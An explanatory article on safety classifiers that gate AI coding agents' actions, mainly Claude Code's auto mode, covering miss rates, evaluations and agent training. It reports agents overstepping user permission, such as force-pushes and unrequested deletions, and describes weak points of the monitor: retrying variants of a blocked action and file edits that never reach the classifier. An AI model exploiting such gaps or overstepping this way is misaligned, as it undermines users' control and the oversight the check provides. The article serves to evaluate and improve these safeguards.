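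The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logging, or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user has authorised. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. It must also consider a command's real effect rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to examine the script. It therefore makes a rough prediction, but it doesn't simulate what will happen on the user's machine.

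When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A person has to take over after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. An agent that keeps trying variants of an unauthorised action could still get one through before then. If each variant had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, there would be a 43 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts.

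### False alarms and misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for both stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them later.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
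|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but cannot reduce misses. To see why Anthropic accepted the extra misses, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 actions are overeager. The first stage alone would stop 93 of them but also block about 8,500 harmless actions. With both stages, auto mode would stop 83 and block about 400 harmless actions. Users facing 8,500 false alarms would probably switch the check off.

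The 17 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a classifier to catch too.

### Danger is easier to recognise than consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval to the new one.

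To block such an action, a classifier has to detect both that it is dangerous and that the user hasn't agreed to it. If it detected the danger 98 per cent of the time and the lack of consent 85 per cent of the time, it would miss 17 per cent of overeager actions, mostly because it failed to detect the lack of consent. A better forecast would barely help, because it could establish that a force-push will erase a colleague's work, but not whether the user meant "clean up" to include that. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every attempt so far has done more harm than good.

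The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it received only the commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

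The disadvantage is that the classifier may lack a fact it needs. If an agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Likewise, if an agent had listed the folders in September and found the junctions, a classifier with this design wouldn't have received the listing and would have had to infer from the script alone that deleting the mirror could destroy files elsewhere.

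According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the state of the project's version control before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier also receives information on whether the destination is public or private. A forecast would need these facts too, so the difference between forecasting and judging is getting smaller.

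Another approach is to let the command run provisionally. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests several approval systems for coding agents, including one that takes consequences into account. If a system blocks a command, the test environment rolls it back and gives the agent the reason. Such a check could look at which files had changed instead of predicting which would change, but only for changes that the rollback covers.

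### An independent test with an 81 per cent miss rate

Auto mode did much worse when other researchers tested it. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but didn't specify exactly what the agent could act on. The tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment was.

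Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on 253 actions the agent took. Another language model, with people checking its work, judged which went beyond the user's permission. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81 per cent). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones (20 per cent), compared with 0.4 per cent in Anthropic's data.

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing files in the project folder. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and auto mode lets them all through. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3 per cent). The other 51 misses were edits. Auto mode's designers had assumed that version control makes such edits safe enough, which is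 reasonable for source code but not for a file that controls which services are running.

The remaining gap, between 70 and 17 per cent, probably comes mostly from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so nearly every decision depended on how far the user's consent extended, and Anthropic had found most of its misses in decisions of that kind. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and people had already recognised them as going too far. Ji and colleagues also used a different definition, counting any action outside the user's permission, even a small one. Neither figure is the miss rate an average user should expect.

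Auto mode seems to respond to how dangerous an action looks, and a precise action on the wrong target doesn't look dangerous. It missed 94.4 per cent of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, and 77.6 per cent when it concerned the largest group of objects. It also blocked 34.8 per cent of authorised actions in high-risk environments, compared with 9.2 per cent in low-risk ones.

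Both sets of results date from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The test by Ji and colleagues is still useful because it shows which kinds of cases to try on the new version.

### Is a person any better?

A check's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would miss the same things. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

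| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking the testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate didn't change.

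The study gives strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them properly, but its design favours the classifier in two ways. The testers had nothing to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test the cases that are hardest for the classifier, where it's unclear whether the user consented. The comparison also doesn't show how often the testers and the classifier would have blocked harmless commands.

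Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

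These users were doing real work, but they had chosen their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be working on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, ten sessions with serious harm would be 6.3 per cent of 159 flagged sessions with manual approval, but 2.4 per cent of 417 flagged sessions in auto mode. The grader was a language model, so it may have made some of the same mistakes about consent as the classifier.

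The two studies make it likely that auto mode is safer than the way most people use permission prompts. They don't show that it is safer than careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode by default on every plan.

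People may also be better at judging an agent's plan than its individual commands. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of these rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. Still, people can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, and they can compare that with what they wanted more easily than they can a line of code.

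### Training agents to know what their tools do

An agent that asks before doing something irreversible leaves less for a separate check to catch. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to do this in a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool in the simulation declares one of four effects:

- Pure tools only calculate something, such as the date of next Friday.
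- Read tools look at data without changing it.
- Write tools make changes that the agent can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- Destructive tools do something that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event or sending an email.

Each tool also declares which data it reads and changes, and whether using it twice has the same result as using it once.

With these declarations, a program can check an agent's actions without a language model as the judge. It replays the actions and checks them against three rules: the user must confirm every destructive action, the agent must not repeat an action if that would create a duplicate, and the agent must read data before changing it. An agent that cancels a meeting without asking breaks the first rule, and one that creates the same meeting twice breaks the second.

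Before training, a model with four billion parameters took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it took no destructive actions without confirmation, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent. Unlike the general safety instructions in the SafePred tests, the training made the agent both safer and more useful. Adding examples of mistakes to avoid brought no further improvement.

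Some cautious examples in the training data made a model worse at using tools. Public collections of training examples contain stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". A model trained on them still did almost perfectly in the simulated office, but its accuracy on one part of a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0 to 31.4 per cent because it had learned not to use tools. Removing the refusals from the training data brought its accuracy back up to 84.8 per cent.

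The habit of asking first carried over only partly to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the trained model in a simulated online shop, where destructive actions include placing an order and requesting a refund. It completed 83 per cent of tasks there, up from 74 per cent before training, but lost much of the habit. It had apparently linked asking to the names of the office tools rather than to their effects. Adding the declared effects to the tools' descriptions and varying the names during training helped only a little.

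Larger models also have trouble with the effects of their actions. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li, in which leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Changing the tools so that each request carried a unique key, which let the system ignore duplicates, cut the rate of repeated actions from 28 to 4 per cent.

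Declared effects work best for tools with a single purpose. A coding agent does much of its work through a command line, which can list a folder or erase a disk, so one label can't cover everything it does. Labelling each command would help, and a "destructive" label on the September script might have made the agent ask first. But the agent would also have had to declare which files the script would change, and it would presumably have named only the mirror.
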